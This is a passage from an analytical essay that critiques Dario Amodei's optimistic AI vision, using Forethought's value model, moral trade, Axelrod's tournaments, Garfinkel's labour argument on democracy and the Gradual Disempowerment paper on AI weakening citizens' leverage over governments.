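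Neither essay mentions Amodei, but his vision of cured diseases, abundance, peace and personal freedom is recognisably a common-sense utopia. It is more specific about politics, since common-sense utopia as described has no particular form of government. It is narrower in other ways, since none of his five headings covers animals or digital minds. MacAskill remarks that someone asked to picture utopia might describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws. That would explain why so many attempts to envision a good world arrive "roughly here", as Amodei puts it. People agree about which present evils to remove, and they haven't yet had to choose much beyond that.

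To show how a splendid future could still lose most of its possible value, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model. Let the value of the future be the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

Each factor averages 0.5. Because the factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, or 2^−N. With five factors that is 1/32, about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is only 0.033. In this model, the best feasible future is defined as the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. A mostly-great future is defined as one with at least half that value, and only about 1.5% of futures in the model qualify.

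The result depends on the model's assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get freedom right may also treat digital minds well, and if all five factors always moved together, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times the model's average. The model also multiplies the factors, so a low value for any one of them makes the total low. That is reasonable for chronic pain, which can ruin an otherwise good life, but it seems too harsh for a shortage of diversity. Finally, the model leaves out deliberate efforts to improve the weakest factor.

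How close a society comes to the best possible future also depends on how much size matters. Humanity could possibly reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to the resources people put to good use, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. If value has a ceiling, common-sense utopia could come close to it. In one illustration, Forethought gives common-sense utopia 0.0001 of the best feasible value on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the views with a ceiling. Forethought argues that most views with a ceiling are hard to satisfy too, often because even a tiny amount of suffering keeps a society far from the ceiling.

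### A good future without full agreement

Amodei describes a world "much better than the world today", not the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that the future could be staggeringly better than the present and still fall far short of its potential. His limited claim is enough to answer the complaint about empty galaxies, since few people would call a happy and peaceful world a failure because it was too small. But it doesn't address the possibility of a hidden catastrophe. If the comfort of that world depended on the misery of a trillion digital workers, it would be bad by ordinary standards, and the humans in it might not notice.

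He could also hope that better advice will settle the many moral disagreements that are about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI could show one of them to be mistaken. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it. People may well choose their AI advisers the same way. Abundance may not make people much more generous either. The Forethought essay estimates that billionaires could earn $800 billion a year on their wealth of about $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

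The most promising reply is that people who never agree can still make deals. In a moral trade, each side thinks the exchange makes the world better. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering. People content with a common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way while those who want as many happy beings as possible take the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make such contracts easy to make and enforce. They think trade is more likely than general agreement to lead to a mostly-great future. Considerations like these helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% of its potential to between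 5% and 10%.

Trade also suits a liberal future, because it needs secure rights and enforceable contracts but no shared ideals. But two groups that both want every galaxy for their own god have little to offer each other. Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extort money from someone who does. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and the resulting suffering counted a hundred times as heavily as happiness, it would outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. And if only a few people hold power, everyone else's views may be left out of the bargaining.

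## Whether fair and cooperative societies win

Amodei calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy", citing a novel and a blog post as support. This suggests that generous societies outlast ruthless ones even when nobody has won a moral argument, which gives him a reason to expect that decent people will hold enough power to be included in the bargaining.

### A board game and a parable

The novel is Banks's *The Player of Games*, from 1988. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, travels to the Empire of Azad, a cruel military state that picks its rulers through an enormous board game. The game is so intricate that people play it according to their politics. In the last match, Gurgeh and the emperor each play in a way that reflects their own society, and Gurgeh gets the upper hand. Amodei sees this as the Culture's values winning even at a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive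 society.

Amodei's summary leaves out that the match was arranged by the Culture's secret service, which wants the Empire to collapse. The Culture is far stronger than the Empire. A drone working for the secret service blackmails Gurgeh into going, and he spends the two-year voyage practising against a superintelligent ship. When the emperor sees that he is losing, he fires at Gurgeh, but a Culture drone deflects the shot and it kills the emperor. The Culture has both good values and superior machines, so even if the story were true, we couldn't tell which had brought the Empire down. Because Banks chose the winner, the novel can help readers imagine how cooperation might beat conquest, but it can't show how often that happens.

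Amodei's description of a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, fits "The Goddess of Everything Else", a parable from 2015, though Amodei doesn't give the title. The Goddess of Cancer fills the world with living things and orders them to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival can't cancel the order, so she persuades the creatures that they will multiply better if they work together. Cells join into bodies, animals into groups, and people into societies that trade and make art, until their descendants no longer feel the command.

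Biology gives this some support, since cells that worked together in bodies left a great many descendants. But the cells in a body have no individual rights, and the immune system kills those that misbehave. Cooperation inside a group has also often made the group better at conquering its neighbours, as with ants and the Roman army. Of Amodei's four intuitions, evolution therefore gives some support to cooperation but very little to autonomy.

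Better evidence comes from a contest whose organiser didn't choose the winner. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a simple game against one another many times. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

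Cooperation can earn more than cheating when a game is repeated. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that your opponent will cooperate until you cheat and then never again. If you always cooperate, you can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. If you cheat from the start, you get 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is 1/2 or more. But this depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. A cheat whose victim can't retaliate collects 5 points in every round, so cheating earns more however long the game goes on.

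Alexander gave a much darker account of competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a year before the parable. Alexander uses Moloch, a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. Once one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing it, the others must do the same or be replaced.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the rest earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch his filter off, and when they all do, nobody earns anything. Alexander's remedy was a superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to stop the competition.

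The two posts are compatible. Cooperation wins where somebody can penalize cheating, but without such penalties competition destroys what people value. Whether liberal societies keep winning therefore depends on whether ordinary people can still penalize their rulers.

### Why rulers needed the ruled

So far democracies have done well against their rivals. *The quiet vindication of Fukuyama*, a blog post, defends the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's 1989 claim that liberal democracy is the final form of government, though it concedes that democracy may take a long time to win. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies spread, cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy. Democracies also tend to win their wars, perhaps because leaders who face voters choose them carefully. Open debate helps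 governments notice their mistakes, whereas Soviet planners could never process enough information to run an economy well. Some of this evidence is shaky. Studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more, for instance, and von Knebel warns that small samples make it hard to separate causes.

One problem for Amodei's claim is that much of this success may have depended on rulers needing the people they ruled. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argues this in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). He starts from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy because they would lose power and become subject to policies that other people choose. They give way when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from revolt, and industrialisation changed both. Peasants can divide up a landed estate, but a car factory is hard to divide, and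 its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefited from educated workers, so they had less reason to resent paying for schools. Meanwhile people moved into cities, where they could organise, and governments needed them for mass armies.

The history fits this fairly well. According to von Knebel, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments were asking people to fight and pay for them. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel still doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what rulers feared, since a general strike can stop a country without anyone firing a shot.

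*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from elites to whole states. Citizens visibly influence a government through elections, but the paper suggests they may have more influence because the state can't function without their work, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow it.

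Powerful AI could remove these dependencies one after another:

1. Machines do most of the work, so strikes lose their force, and schooling the population no longer makes the country much richer.
2. Tax revenue comes mainly from AI companies. The government then resembles that of an oil state, which can pay its soldiers and buy off its rivals without asking the public for money.
3. Automated police and weapons replace people who might have refused to fire on a crowd, and surveillance catches most protests before they start.
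4. Most people live on welfare payments, so they have good reason to vote for heavy redistribution, and the owners of the machines have more to lose from letting them vote.

Garfinkel pictures the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions allow democracy to flourish. Democracy could weaken as societies leave the valley, even without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections but whose politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Crime might be low and public services excellent even as voters lose influence over what happens.

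On this argument, one past advantage of humane societies also becomes a disadvantage. Today, money spent on schools and hospitals partly pays for itself, because healthy and educated people produce more. If machines do the work instead, that spending becomes a pure cost in any contest with a country that spends less. Suppose a ruthless country grows by 20% a year, and a humane one that starts at the same size grows by 18% because it spends more on its people. After fifty years, the ruthless country's economy is about 2.3 times as large. The humane country could still survive, since a smaller country can defend itself or find allies, but decency would no longer bring the advantage that Amodei's phrase "winning strategy" implies.

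### Votes without work

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to house AI agents in special corporations, offers the simplest reply, that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax the corporations and share out the money. There is some evidence for this reply. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet elected governments spend enormous sums on them, in large part because they vote. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had solid democratic institutions before the money arrived.

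Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, though neither is quite the case Garfinkel has in mind. Pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and engineers.

The oil comparison also needs more care. *Position* (2026), which proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens live comfortably by world standards, but they can't vote out their king. A rich AI state could likewise pay its people generously and give them no say in government.

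Other critics question how far the loss of influence would go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules or take the authority back. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to show that people would have no realistic way to regain their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power, although a public that was losing its jobs might well interrupt it.

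Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profits on shaping opinion and policy, which would make further replacement harder to resist. This seems plausible, but such pressure would not guarantee the outcome, since voters have sometimes beaten rich industries.

Garfinkel didn't think his argument was conclusive. He saw about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader replied that he had given few figures on how often two-century trends reverse, and suggested staying closer to 50/50. Ancient Greek democracy and European witch-hunting both faded after a few centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted. Garfinkel praised the comment and agreed that a database of such trends would help.

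The labour argument is more convincing about dictatorships than about established democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that wealth helps existing democracies survive, but found no good evidence that it turns dictatorships into democracies. When powerful AI arrives, a rich democracy will already have courts, parties and voters who expect to be consulted. A dictator with automated police and his own AI revenue would have even less reason to share power than dictators have now. By the V-Dem Institute's count, about three quarters of humanity already live in autocracies, so the tendency Amodei relies on could stop while most people still live under autocratic rule.

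### The coalition of democracies

Amodei accepts the economic premise of the labour argument. In the work section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer keeps humans employed, and that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He treats this as a problem of income and meaning, and doesn't discuss what happens to democracy when voters are no longer workers.

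Amodei's answer to the threat of autocracy is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead by securing their supply of chips, building AI quickly and delaying their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would also offer to share the benefits of AI, which he compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the offer. He hopes this would give democracies a lasting lead, which he calls an "eternal 1991".

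He also thinks AI could weaken dictators from within. Better health and education should make people value self-expression more, and free information could show dissidents how many others agree with them. His most interesting suggestion is to put a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, on everyone's phone. This would give citizens a new source of power as the old ones disappear. But many of the police stood aside when the crowds came for Milošević in 2000, and advice on winning over police would be of little use against machines that can't be persuaded.

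The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, largely because nobody knows how to control the systems the race would produce. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs finds the division into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and notes the unhappy history of the word "entente", which Britain, France and Russia used for their alignment before the First World War. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but thinks such an adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

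Another problem with an eternal 1991 is that it would be a kind of lock-in. A durable lead is welcome only if the countries holding it remain democracies. V-Dem puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, and if the United States, the coalition's leading member, became an autocracy after winning, the same lead would protect its new rulers.

By January 2026 Amodei shared this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, then AI companies, including his own. He also accepts the part of the labour argument that concerns soldiers and police. He writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to their inhumanity, but an AI-enabled autocracy would not have those limits.

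Amodei doubts that the usual safeguards would hold. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disrupt the satellites that warn of an attack, so nuclear weapons may not deter a country that has such AI. Defences against drones and propaganda would need AI of similar strength, and whoever leads in AI may be impossible to catch up with if they use it to build better AI. Even a balance between several powers could leave each free to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

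Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI but also to limit how they use it. He says they should use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants an international taboo that treats the worst uses as crimes against humanity. With drone armies, he mainly fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might share oversight.

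This is his most useful answer to Garfinkel, because the law would keep rulers dependent on other people even after they stopped needing them. But as in Alexander's fish farm example, each government has a reason to drop the rule unless its rivals keep it too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that insists on human involvement in defence may fall behind one that doesn't.

In the passage on the taboo, Amodei compares autocracy with feudalism to support an "even stronger version" of his position, that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. The comparison does not help him. Feudalism gave way in large part because towns and factories needed workers who were free to move and sell their labour, and powerful AI would remove that kind of need for workers.

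Amodei had previously favoured laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory testing and auditing, modelled on aviation, with the power to block or reverse a model's release. He also listed the balance of power between state and society among five areas of policy that AI would force governments to rethink. Asking more of governments makes the good outcome depend even more on legislatures, whose slowness he compares in the same essay to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

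### Who runs the Culture

The Culture has already been through the change that Garfinkel fears. A commenter under daHIFI's post quoted Banks's essay on the novels, which describes an automated civilisation where human labour is indistinguishable from play and nobody exploits anyone, machines included. Its citizens live well because the Minds are fond of them. They can't strike, because nobody needs their work, and they couldn't defeat the Minds in a revolt.

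This makes the Culture an argument for aligned AI more than for democracy. Banks lets every citizen vote in referendums, so they aren't simply subjects, but a vote against the Minds would count only if the Minds chose to respect it. People could reasonably prefer such a life to most lives in history, though it isn't self-government in the sense Amodei defends elsewhere, where citizens can remove those who hold power over them.

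Amodei describes a similar arrangement in one of his guesses about the economy after human labour. AI systems might run their own capitalist economy and give people resources based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward, with judgments ultimately derived from human values. He adds that every such scheme has many possible problems. One is that people who disliked the judgments would have to appeal to the systems that made them. Gurgeh is in much the same position in *The Player of Games*, where he learns the purpose of his match only after it ends.
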